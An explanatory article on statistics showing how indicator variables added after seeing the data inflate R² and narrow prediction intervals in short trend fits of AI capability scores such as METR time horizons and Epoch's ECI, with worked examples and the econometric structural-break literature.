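# Overfitting from after-the-fact event indicators in short trend extrapolations of AI progress

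## What is a post hoc event indicator?

A post hoc event indicator is a variable that an analyst adds to a fitted trend, after looking at the data, to account for observations that lie off the trend. It equals 1 when a named event applies, such as the launch of a particular AI model or the arrival of a new training method, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians also call it a dummy variable, and SAS's *Using Predictor Variables*, a manual for forecasting software, calls it an intervention. Such variables have ordinary uses, such as accounting for a strike in sales data. They are riskier in forecasts of AI progress, where a trend often rests on a dozen models or fewer, because with so few points a couple of extra variables can make a mediocre fit look almost exact.

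Suppose an analyst plots the benchmark scores of eight AI models against their release dates. Six fall close to a straight line, but the third model sits well below it and the seventh well above. The analyst explains that the third was a rushed release and the seventh was the first to use a new training method. The analyst then adds one indicator for each of these two models, refits, and reports that the regression accounts for 99% of the variation in scores. That figure is calculated correctly, but six of the models already lay near the line, and the regression matches the other two exactly because each has its own indicator. The 99% therefore doesn't measure how well the line will predict a ninth model's score.

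### What the scores measure

The best-known trend lines of AI progress use one of two scores. One is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and times them. (For some tasks it has no reliable timing and uses an expert's estimate.) It then runs each AI on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success p to the human time h:

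log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ h

A model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached around 50 minutes. Because horizons grow by multiplication, analysts fit the trend to their logarithms, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. METR first estimated that doubling time at about seven months.

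The other score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one number, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out. Each AI gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

so an AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the values together, which makes it possible to compare two AIs that never took the same test, provided other AIs link the tests. By convention Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and cautions that its numbers are not comparable with the public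 ones.

Neither score depends on when a model came out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* likewise assumes nothing about dates. So if the scores fall along a line over time, that is a finding about the data. Analysts plot scores against release date because they want to know how much capability grows per year. Dates are also practical for forecasting because their future values are known, whereas nobody knows in advance which future models will merit an event indicator.

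Each point on these plots is also an estimate with error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The same update raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one GPT-4 version by 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. The differences came mainly from changes to METR's tasks and variation between repeated runs. A model can therefore fall above or below the trend line for reasons unrelated to any event in its history.

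### The line and its errors

A trend regression has the form

y = a + bt + error

where y is the score (or the log of the time horizon), t the release date, a the intercept and b the slope, in points per year. The standard method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the squared residuals add up to as little as possible. A residual is the gap between an observed score and the line.

R² is the usual measure of in-sample fit, or how closely the line matches the data it was fitted to. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations from the average score. At 0 the line explains none of the variation in scores, and at 1 it passes through every point. Adding a variable can never lower R², because least squares could give the new variable a coefficient of zero. Adjusted R² includes a penalty for each added variable.

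High R² values are easy to get in short series. Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from other scores and got an R² of 0.85 with their combined index. A single mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, gave 0.97, but only around ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues suspected that the small sample explained the higher value. A series made up only of record-setting models also tends to have a high R² against time, because its scores can only go up and any steadily rising sequence correlates strongly with time.

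Degrees of freedom are the number of observations minus the number of coefficients the analyst estimates from them. A straight line fitted to eight scores has two coefficients, a slope and an intercept, so it leaves six degrees of freedom. Adding two event indicators leaves four. With eight separate coefficients none would remain, so R² would be 1 and the analyst could not estimate from the data how large the errors usually are.

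That information matters because it sets the width of the prediction interval, the range in which a new observation should fall with a stated probability. For a straight line, the interval at a future date t₀ is

forecast ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of observations, t̄ is their average date, and s is the typical size of a residual, adjusted for degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's level. The last term, which grows with distance from the data, accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope. For a 90% interval, the multiplier k is 1.94 with six degrees of freedom, 2.13 with four and 2.92 with two.

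Epoch AI publishes intervals of this kind for the next record-setting model on the ECI, widened to allow for uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval runs from 158.9 to 166.9 in June 2026, when the data used for the fit end, and from 166.2 to 176.4 by 1 January 2027. It widens by about two points in less than seven months.

Forecasters care about out-of-sample error, which is how far predictions miss data not used in the fit. In-sample fit is a poor guide to this error. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data that match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

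Overfitting is a good in-sample fit that comes from accidents of the data. *How prevalent is overfitting of regression models?* (Dalicandro, Harder and colleagues, 2021) quotes Babyak's 2004 definition, "capitalizing on the idiosyncratic characteristics of the sample at hand". Babyak's rule of thumb is at least 10 to 15 observations for each variable in the regression. The analyst with eight scores has three variables (the date and two indicators), so fewer than three observations for each, and would need 30 to 45 models to meet the rule. It is only a rule of thumb, but the shortfall is large compared with regressions in psychology. Only 16 of the 286 regressions that Dalicandro and colleagues checked in three psychology journals had fewer than 10 observations or events per variable.

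### Four kinds of event term

Several standard examples involve reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

| Term | Its value | AI example | Value for a future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse indicator | 1 for one observation, 0 for all others | A term for Claude Mythos Preview alone | 0 |
| Step indicator | 0 before a date, 1 from then on | A one-time jump in the ECI for all models since September 2024 | 1 |
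| Slope change | 0 before a date, then the time elapsed since it | Faster growth in the ECI from April 2024 onwards | Positive, and larger every year |
| Group indicator | 1 for every member of a group | A term shared by all reasoning models | 1 if the model belongs to the group, otherwise 0 |

The breakpoint is the date at which a step or slope change begins. An impulse indicator affects a forecast only indirectly, by removing one model's influence on the fitted line. Step indicators and slope changes continue into the forecast period. SAS warns users that after a step, the average level of the earlier data no longer influences the forecast, and that after a slope change, the earlier trend no longer does. If the two segments have to meet, however, the early data still help determine where they join. An analyst who adds a slope change is in effect choosing to forecast from the later part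 of the series.

To use a group indicator, someone must decide which group each new model belongs to. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the reasoning and non-reasoning groups overlap in time, because Epoch AI counts GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning even though it came out in February 2025, months after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a separate line to each group, with its own level and slope, and finds that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others 6. Every model after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model, so a forecast for 2027 uses the faster line. The gap between the two lines' forecasts grows by 8 points for each year ahead.

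### Why AI series are short

Most trend lines use a frontier series, which keeps only the models that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI's September table has roughly 230 models, but its two trend lines use only 23 of them, 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning. In METR's time-horizon data, 17 of the 33 models in the first version were record-setters, as were 11 of the 14 in the January 2026 version. Anthropic's trend line used its own eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

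The filter is reasonable because small or cheap models show little about the limits of the technology. But record-setting models are released slowly; the 13 reasoning models span 21 months. Some candidates also never get a score. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

Analysts also can't easily extend a series by going further back or waiting longer, because benchmarks are useful only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Combining benchmarks helps, but the ECI still leaves out models from before 2023 for lack of data. There are too few hard tests for the most capable models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too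 easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left that model's AECI score with a wide margin of error. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

The remaining points also carry less information than the same number of independent points would. The formula for a prediction interval treats errors as independent, but successive models from one laboratory share data, methods and priorities. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's line, including o3 and o3-pro, which came out two months apart and differ by less than half a point. Laboratories also have lasting specialities. Epoch AI reports that, across most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than expected from their general ECI. If a benchmark collection favours one laboratory's strengths, several of that laboratory's models will sit above the line together, which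 can easily be mistaken for an event.

### Why analysts add event terms

Analysts usually add these terms in good faith, and they often know something real about the model. When Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier AECI trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers. An analyst who knows this may feel that it would be less honest to leave it out of the regression. But even if the explanation is entirely right, the next model may or may not show a similar gain. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

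The plot adds to the temptation to use an indicator. Among eight points, an outlier is easy to see, and one at the end of the series can tilt the whole fitted line. Someone who needs a single number for the yearly rate of progress will not want it to depend on one release. An indicator seems to solve this problem without deleting anything, because the model stays in the table while the slope becomes more stable and R² rises.

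An indicator's name can also suggest that the analyst knows more than they do. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models represents several changes that occurred within the same few months: more computation while answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning after the main training run, and written-out reasoning. One indicator cannot separate their effects, and a forecaster who extends it into 2027 assumes that whichever of them mattered will keep contributing at the same rate.

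## How does an indicator raise the fit without improving the forecast?

An impulse indicator raises the fit because the regression matches one observation exactly, whatever its value, and fits the line to the others alone. Because the indicator is 0 at every future date, it can change the forecast only through the line's slope and intercept. It can also change the prediction interval by changing the estimate of how noisy the data are. In a short series, the effect on the interval is often larger and tends to make the forecast look more certain than it is.

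### An impulse indicator deletes its observation

Suppose an analyst gives observation k its own indicator, d, with coefficient c. Least squares picks a, b and c to minimise the sum of squared residuals:

Σ (yᵢ − a − btᵢ − cdᵢ)²

Since d is 0 everywhere except at k, the coefficient c appears in only one term of the sum, (yₖ − a − btₖ − c)². For any a and b, setting c = yₖ − a − btₖ makes this term zero. The best a and b are therefore the ones that minimise the squared residuals of the other observations, which are the values the analyst would get by deleting observation k. So c is the error that a line fitted without observation k makes in predicting it.

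Salkever (1976), in *The use of dummy variables to compute predictions, prediction errors, and confidence intervals*, used this equivalence as a computing shortcut: giving each held-back observation its own indicator produces all the prediction errors and their standard errors in a single regression. Kiraci's *Confirmation, Correction and Improvement for Outlier Validation using Dummy Variables* proves the result for any number of variables and indicators. The SAS manual warns that a point intervention, its name for an impulse indicator, effectively removes the point from the analysis.

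An analyst can even work out c from the plain line, without fitting a second regression. *How much should we trust R2 and adjusted R2* (2023) gives the formula for the error in predicting an observation from all the others:

c = e / (1 − h)

Here e is the observation's residual from the plain line and h is its leverage, which measures how strongly the observation pulls the line towards itself. For a straight line, h = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² measures the spread of the dates. Leverage is always positive, so adding an indicator for an outlier increases its distance from the line, because the outlier had pulled the plain line slightly towards itself.

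### A worked example

In an invented series, the scores at dates t = 1 to 8 are 2, 3, 3, 9, 6, 4, 8 and 9. The fourth score looks high and the sixth looks low, so an analyst might give each its own indicator.

| | Plain line | Indicators at t = 4 and t = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Intercept | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| Sum of squared residuals | 25.4 | 0.79 |
| R² | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Degrees of freedom | 6 | 4 |
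| Residual standard deviation, s | 2.06 | 0.44 |
| Forecast for t = 9 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 95% prediction interval | ±6.4 | ±1.6 |

For the plain line, the average date is 4.5 and the average score 5.5. The products (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) add up to 37 and Sxx is 42, so the slope is 37/42 = 0.88. The squared deviations of the scores from their average add up to 58, which gives an R² of 1 − 25.4/58 = 0.56. The residual standard deviation is √(25.4/6) = 2.06. With six degrees of freedom the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.45, so the interval for t = 9 is

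2.45 × 2.06 × √(1 + 1/8 + 4.5²/42) = 6.4

on either side of the forecast.

With the two indicators, only six observations determine the line. Their average date is 4.33, the products add up to 40.67 and Sxx is 39.33, so the slope is 1.03. The residual standard deviation is √(0.79/4) = 0.44, and the interval becomes

2.78 × 0.44 × √(1 + 1/6 + 4.67²/39.33) = 1.6

The forecast has moved by half a point, while the interval has shrunk to a quarter of its former width. Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from s, which falls by a factor of 4.6. The fourth and sixth scores accounted for 92% of the plain line's squared residuals, and the indicators set both residuals to zero. The lost degrees of freedom raise the multiplier only from 2.45 to 2.78. The slope also looks much more precise because its standard error drops from 0.32 to 0.07, although fewer points now determine it.

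The two removed scores show that the new interval is too narrow. At t = 4 the new line passes through 4.8 and the actual score was 9, a miss of +4.2. At t = 6 it passes through 6.9 and the score was 4, a miss of −2.9. These misses are also the indicators' coefficients. According to the new regression, 95% of observations at those two dates should fall within about 1.3 or 1.4 of the line, but two of the analyst's eight observations fall well outside that range. A forecaster with no other information would put the chance of another such miss nearer one in four.

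The narrow interval would be right if the causes of the two misses could not recur, for instance if someone had mistyped both scores. But a rushed release or a new training method can recur, and the forecast leaves out that possibility because the indicators are 0 at every future date.

Adding the indicators gives the same line and the same forecast as deleting the two points, but R² is 0.986 instead of 0.982. It is higher because the regression with indicators still includes the outliers in the total variation and counts their deviations as explained. Kiraci proves that R² is always higher with indicators when the points are out of line with the rest, and gives an example with a larger gap. In a simulated series of 21 observations with one outlier, R² is 0.39 after deleting the outlier and 0.51 with an indicator for it. The two regressions have identical slopes and intercepts, so the higher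 R² does not mean better forecasts.

### The same problem in pandemic data

Economists faced a large-scale version of this problem in 2020, when a few months of pandemic data showed far larger movements than any earlier data. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) studied the problem in a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several economic series from their own past values. They estimated that the typical size of unexpected movements was about 17 times normal in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May.

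In *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the extreme pandemic months worked well for estimating the coefficients. The estimated response of the economy to a rise in unemployment was very similar to the one from their preferred model, which kept those months but allowed for noisier data. Treating the months as ordinary data gave explosive and unreasonable responses. But dropping them was a mistake for forecasting, because the model then had no data showing that the economy had become more volatile, and its forecast ranges for consumption were too narrow. An earlier version of the paper said that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the published version says it "may underestimate" it. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) also found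 that treating extreme months as missing can give considerably tighter forecast ranges than a model that allows for occasional outliers.

Hendry and Santos (2003), in *Regression Models with Data-based Indicator Variables*, are more favourable to indicators. In one simulation, they generated series of 200 observations with occasional very large errors, then gave an indicator to every observation more than 2.5 standard deviations from the line. With the heaviest tails, the regression detected a real effect in 56% of runs with the indicators and 35% without them. The average estimate of the effect was close to its true value either way. This is a good reason to use indicators when measuring a slope. But the simulation did not test prediction intervals, and Hendry and Santos assume that shocks "keep on happening, but not every period". If they do, a prediction interval for the next observation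 has to allow for one.

### When the forecast does move

In the worked example the forecast barely changed, but this partly depended on where the outliers were. A straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the past scores, and the weight on observation i is

wᵢ = 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)(tᵢ − t̄)/Sxx

For a forecast at t₀ = 9, the fourth score has a weight of 0.07, the sixth 0.29 and the eighth 0.50. The first score has a weight of −0.25, since a higher starting point makes the line flatter. Adding indicators changes the forecast by minus the sum of each indicator's coefficient times its observation's weight. Here the change is −(0.07 × 4.18) + (0.29 × 2.89), or about +0.5. The two effects partly cancel because the fourth score is high and the sixth is low. With an indicator for the fourth score alone, the forecast would be 9.1, and with one for the sixth alone, it would be 10.4.

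An outlier at either end of the series affects the slope more. In Kiraci's simulated data, the outlier lies far to the left of the other 20 points, and giving it an indicator nearly doubles the estimated slope, from 0.028 to 0.053. That is much closer to 0.049, the slope used to generate the data. An impulse indicator would improve forecasts here, but deleting the point would improve them by the same amount.

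Indicators can also change a forecast in models that use past values as predictors. *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) gave each month from March to August 2020 its own indicator in a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1975 to March 2022. Those six months were about 1% of the sample. Without the indicators, the model forecast that unemployment would start rising almost immediately, but with them it forecast that unemployment would first fall for about eight months. All six indicators were 0 throughout the forecast period, so they affected the forecast only by changing the model's other coefficients.

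### The newest observation

An analyst can extend an indicator for the last observation in a series into the future either as an impulse indicator, which returns to 0 at the next date, or as a step indicator, which stays at 1. Within the data, both are 0 for every observation except the last and 1 for the last, so they give the same line, R² and residuals.

The forecasts can differ a great deal. Suppose the eighth score in the example had been 14 instead of 9. A line through the first seven scores predicts 8.3 for t = 8, so the indicator's coefficient is 5.7. If the indicator returns to 0, the forecast for t = 9 is 9.1. If it stays at 1, the forecast is 14.8. The plain line, with no indicator, gives 12.0, about halfway between them. The analyst can't choose among these forecasts using the eight scores alone, and needs other information to judge whether the newest model's lead will last.

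Hendry and Santos compare returning the indicator to 0 with keeping it at 1 when the underlying process has not changed. Returning it to 0 does little harm to the forecast, because it only wastes one observation, and the harm shrinks roughly with the square of the sample size. Keeping it at 1 doubles the variance of the forecast error, because that error then includes the random errors of both the last observation and the next one. When the last observation is a one-off outlier, they find that an indicator that returns to 0 improves the forecast even if the outlier is fairly small.

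Waiting for more data does not help an analyst measure a one-off event more accurately. Only one observation carries information about an impulse indicator's coefficient, so the uncertainty in that coefficient never falls below the noise in that observation, however long the series becomes. By contrast, each later observation helps to measure a lasting step.

### Step indicators

A step indicator that starts at a past event changes every later forecast. The regression is

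y = a + bt + cS

where S is the step indicator. Least squares fits two parallel lines, one on each side of the breakpoint. If ȳ₂ and t̄₂ are the average score and date after the event, the forecast is

ȳ₂ + b(t₀ − t̄₂)

Only the post-event observations therefore set the level of the forecast. The slope b is still estimated from the data on both sides of the event, but only from the rise within each side, because the rise between them now counts towards the step.

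Adding an indicator makes the slope less certain. In the original example, with a breakpoint between t = 5 and t = 6, the dates before it have a spread (sum of squared deviations from their mean) of 10 and the dates after it a spread of 2, so the slope is estimated from a total of 12 instead of 42. The estimated slope rises from 0.88 to 1.58, and the step is −3.9. The step is negative even though the average score rises from 4.6 before the breakpoint to 7.0 after it, because the step is measured from where the earlier line would have gone if it had continued at the new, steeper slope.

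Massey University's *Lecture 18 Piecewise Regression Models* describes a similar case using Indianapolis race speeds, a series with a gap during the Second World War. The regression estimates a 7.1 mph drop across the gap, but the lecture notes that speeds seem to have stopped rising for a while rather than dropped. An analyst who reads a step's coefficient as the effect of an event should check whether the scores rose or fell as the coefficient implies.

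### Slope changes

In one form of slope change, the analyst fits separate lines before and after the breakpoint, each with its own level and slope. The forecast then depends only on the later points. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models likewise depends only on the models in that group. SAS advises that if the trend is the only pattern of interest, it would be simpler to leave the earlier data out of the fit. Keeping the earlier data is useful when they share something else with the later data, such as a seasonal pattern or the amount of noise.

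In the other form, the two segments must meet at the breakpoint, so earlier points still affect the forecast. The analyst adds a variable that is 0 up to the breakpoint and then counts 1, 2, 3 and so on (R-bloggers, *Piecewise linear trends*). With coefficients β₁ on time and β₂ on the new variable, the slope is β₁ before the breakpoint and β₁ + β₂ after it.

Here is what these choices do to the original eight scores:

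| Model | Latest slope | R² | Forecast for t = 9 | 95% interval | Forecast for t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 0.88 | 0.56 | 9.5 | ±6.4 | 12.1 |
| Step from t = 6 | 1.58 | 0.70 | 10.2 | ±6.1 | 14.9 |
| Slope change, joined at t = 5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 8.9 | ±8.9 | 10.9 |
| Slope change, joined at t = 6 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 10.5 | ±10.1 | 14.7 |
| Separate lines, split between t = 5 and t = 6 | 2.50 | 0.74 | 12.0 | ±9.8 | 19.5 |

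Moving the joined breakpoint by one date turns a slowdown into a speed-up. With the break at t = 5, the slope falls from 1.03 to 0.66, and with the break at t = 6, it rises from 0.73 to 1.39. The two fits have almost the same R². Of the five fits, the separate lines have the highest R² and the highest forecast. Their forecast moves further above the plain line over time, and the gap reaches 7.4 points by t = 12.

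Unlike the impulse indicators, the slope changes do widen the prediction interval here. They leave the scatter around the line largely in place, so s stays near 2, while the slope becomes much harder to estimate. The slope is a weighted sum of the scores, Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ/Sxx. If the scores have independent errors with standard deviation s, the slope's standard error is

s / √Sxx

For n evenly spaced dates one unit apart, Sxx = n(n² − 1)/12, which is 42 for eight points and 2 for three. With the same amount of noise, the standard error of a slope fitted to the last three points is √(42/2), or about 4.6, times that of a slope fitted to all eight. In the example, it rises from 0.32 to 1.46, which is too large to tell a slope of 2.5 from the original 0.88.

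Most of this loss comes from the short time span. Three points spread evenly over the full range, at t = 1, 4.5 and 8, would have an Sxx of 24.5, and the standard error of their slope would be only 1.3 times that of a slope fitted to all eight points. A recent breakpoint makes the slope less certain because the points after it are few and close together.

The ±9.8 interval for the separate lines also depends on the early data, because its noise estimate uses all eight scores. An analyst who used only the last three scores would have one degree of freedom, a multiplier of 12.7, and an interval of about ±28.

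### As many terms as observations

Adding indicators can raise the fit until there are as many coefficients as scores. In the eight-point series, this happens with six indicators plus the slope and intercept. The six indicators remove six observations, and the line runs exactly through the remaining two. R² is then 1 for any eight scores, including random ones.

Hendry and Santos describe nearly the same situation in a model with only an average and no trend. If all but two observations have indicators, they write, "the dummies merely reduce the sample size to 2", and the estimated average is the average of those two.

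Prediction can get worse long before this point. *How much should we trust R2 and adjusted R2* reports a simulation with 100 observations and one useful predictor, which truly accounts for 81% of the variation. Adding 50 columns of random numbers pushed R² above 0.9, but when the regression predicted each observation from the other 99, the corresponding figure fell below 0.65. Impulse indicators do less damage if the analyst places them without regard to the scores, since they only discard data. If the analyst places them on the outliers, they also remove evidence of how large the forecast errors can be.

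With six indicators in the eight-point example, the forecast depends entirely on which two scores the analyst leaves without an indicator. There are 28 possible pairs. If the third and fourth scores have no indicator, the forecast for t = 9 is 39. If the fourth and fifth have none, it is −6. Both regressions have an R² of 1.

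## Why does choosing the event after seeing the data weaken the evidence?

Ordinary significance thresholds are valid only if the analyst chose the event before seeing the data. Someone who picks out the strangest of eight scores and then tests it will often get a seemingly significant result from pure noise. Adjusted R² doesn't solve this problem, because it can correct for the number of terms in a regression but not for the search that led to them.

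### How much R² noise produces

Suppose the scores are normally distributed noise with no trend at all, and the analyst fixes k regressors before seeing them. The expected R² is then

k / (n − 1)

A set of n scores can vary around its average in n − 1 independent directions. Each regressor accounts for the variation in one direction, and in pure noise every direction holds the same share on average, so the expected R² with k regressors is k/(n − 1). With eight scores and three regressors (a date and two event indicators), that is 3/7, or 0.43. R² exceeds 0.83 in one noise series out of twenty.

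Adjusted R² works well in this case. Its formula, 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), gives exactly zero when R² is 3/7.

The adjusted R² correction fails once the analyst chooses terms because they fit the data. In a regression of eight pure-noise scores on a single indicator, with no trend term, R² averages 1/7, or 0.14, if the analyst fixes the indicator's position in advance. Assigning the indicator to the score furthest from the average typically raises R² to a little over 0.4, about as much as three regressors fixed in advance would give. In the eight-point example of the previous section, the indicators at t = 4 and t = 6 raise adjusted R² from 0.49 to 0.98, so the penalty for extra terms is barely visible.

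### Testing the worst of eight points

The high score at t = 4 is the most obvious candidate for an indicator in that example. With an indicator for it alone, the sum of squared residuals falls from 25.4 to 7.54. That leaves five degrees of freedom and a residual standard deviation s of √(7.54/5) = 1.23. The indicator's coefficient is 4.534 and its standard error is s/√(1 − h), where h is the observation's leverage, 0.131. This gives 1.317, so the t-statistic is

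4.534 / 1.317 = 3.44

The t-statistic is farther from zero than 2.57, the usual 5% threshold with five degrees of freedom, and noise alone would produce one this far from zero only 1.8% of the time.

That 1.8% is correct for an analyst who chose t = 4 before seeing any scores. An analyst who picked the worst point afterward would have made the same claim about t = 2 or t = 7 if one of those had stood out, so the relevant probability is the chance that at least one of the eight points would look this extreme. If the eight tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold in 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of noise series. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, which raises the threshold for the test statistic to about 4.5, well above the observed 3.44. Equivalently, the correction raises the 1.8% to roughly 15%.

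The evidence for the pair of indicators is stronger. An F-test of both together gives a probability of about 0.1%. Multiplying by 28, the number of ways to choose two points from eight, gives 2.7%, which is still significant. But the analyst also chose to use two indicators rather than one or three. There are 92 ways to choose one, two or three points, and multiplying by 92 instead gives about 9%. Whether the result is significant depends on how many alternatives the analyst would have considered, which analysts usually don't record.

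The separate t-statistics are even less reliable. An indicator for t = 6 alone has a t-statistic of −1.8, which isn't significant at conventional levels. Adding an indicator for t = 4 changes that t-statistic to −5.9, because the regression then fits the largest miss exactly and its estimate of the noise shrinks. A published table would show only the final regression, with t-statistics of 8.7 and −5.9.

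A result that remains significant after the correction supports only the conclusion that the eight scores don't all share the same normally distributed noise. A series with occasional large deviations from its trend would give the same result, and the narrower prediction interval would be wrong for that series.

### Perron's breaks in the US economy

Around 1990, economists argued over a larger version of this problem: whether a shock to the economy, such as a recession, fades or lasts. If output fluctuates around a fixed trend, it eventually returns to that trend after a shock. If it has what statisticians call a unit root, each shock permanently shifts its level. Nelson and Plosser had tested 14 long annual US series in 1982 and rejected a unit root for only one of them, unemployment.

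Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed the trend to change once in level or slope, because one large break can make the standard test give the wrong result. If output dropped permanently in 1929 but otherwise always returned to its trend, a test that assumes a single unbroken trend line will tend to indicate that all shocks are permanent. Perron therefore added a step at the 1929 crash for most of the long series and a slope change at the 1973 oil shock for postwar GNP. Byrne and Perman (2006) report in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* that this overturned the earlier finding for 10 of the 13 remaining series.

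Perron set his thresholds assuming that the break dates were known in advance. In *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988; journal version 1992), Christiano objected that researchers choose such dates by looking at plots of the data, or by listening to colleagues who have. Using quarterly US GNP from 1948 to 1987, he computed an F statistic for a change in level and slope at each of 154 dates. The statistic had five peaks above the ordinary 5% threshold of 3.1, at dates between 1950 and 1981.

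Christiano then simulated 1,000 series that resembled GNP but had no break, and repeated the search in each one. The largest F statistic exceeded 3.1 in 98% of them. Limiting false positives to 5% required a threshold of 10.2 for the largest statistic. The highest value in the real data was 6.14, for early 1950. Its significance level would have been 0.5% if someone had chosen the date in advance, but it was over 40% after allowing for the search.

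The search explains only part of the threshold's rise from 3.1 to 10.2. GNP moves slowly from quarter to quarter, and for such a series 3.1 is too low even at a single fixed date. For a fixed date in the middle of the sample, the correct threshold was 5.5, and the search accounts for the rest of the rise.

Restricting the search to a plausible period reduced false positives but did not eliminate them. Christiano tested series that had no break, using 5% thresholds that were correct for each date tested on its own. The tests found a break 65–72% of the time when the search covered all dates, 24–28% when it covered the 1970s, and 17–20% when it covered only 1973 to 1978. An analyst who looks only around the oil shock can therefore still have a false-positive rate well above 5%. The analyst may also have picked that period because somebody else had already looked at the whole series.

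Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, also published in 1992, reran Perron's test on all of his series at every possible break date. For each series, they kept the date with the strongest evidence against a unit root, and they derived thresholds that account for this selection. Papell and Prodan (2006), in *Restricted Structural Change and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, report that the test still rejected a unit root for only 3 of the 13 series (real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production). For these three, Zivot and Andrews found stronger evidence against a unit root than Perron had. The test rejected a unit root for three more series with thresholds derived for very large samples, but Papell and Prodan consider those thresholds too lenient for series of this length.

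Perron had a reasonable case for fixing the dates, because the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock were rare events that economists could identify without running a regression. But the economy has had many notable events, and these two stood out partly because of the data. Christiano wrote that anyone proposing a break in 1973 should explain why one was more likely then than in 1950 or 1965.

Perron (1997) replied in *Further Evidence on Breaking Trend Functions in Macroeconomic Variables*, which treated the break dates as unknown, tried several methods of selecting them, and confirmed most of the 1989 rejections. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, pointed out that the Zivot–Andrews test assumes a series with a unit root never has a break, so a rejection might come from a break in a series that does have a unit root. Christiano,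 arguing against Perron, conceded that the strictest thresholds could miss real breaks.

Later studies allowed two breaks per series. A 1997 study by Lumsdaine and Papell searched for any two, while Papell and Prodan required the second to cancel the first, so that the series returned to its original trend.

| Study | Breaks allowed | Choice of dates | Unit root rejected, out of 13 series |
|---|---|---|---|
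| Nelson and Plosser | None | None needed | 0 |
| Perron, 1989 | One | Fixed at known events | 10 |
| Zivot and Andrews | One | Searched | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell | Two | Searched | 5 |
| Papell and Prodan | Two, cancelling out | Searched | 6 |

Economists never settled how many series had a unit root, but they largely agreed that a test should account for the search for a break date. By 1997, Perron's own tests also did so.

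### Testing for a break at an unknown date

The standard way to allow for the search is to make it part of the test. Quandt proposed the idea in 1960, according to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, and Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the general theory. It has four steps:

1. Decide which dates are admissible as breakpoints.
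2. At each admissible date, compute the statistic for adding a break there.
3. Take the largest of these statistics.
4. Compare it with critical values calculated for the largest statistic, not for a single one.

Ordinary critical values don't apply because the break date is a quantity that exists only if there is a break. If there is none, every date is equally meaningless and the largest statistic simply picks out the most misleading one. Corrected values in Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, show how much higher the threshold has to be when one coefficient may change:

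| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 40% of the sample | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

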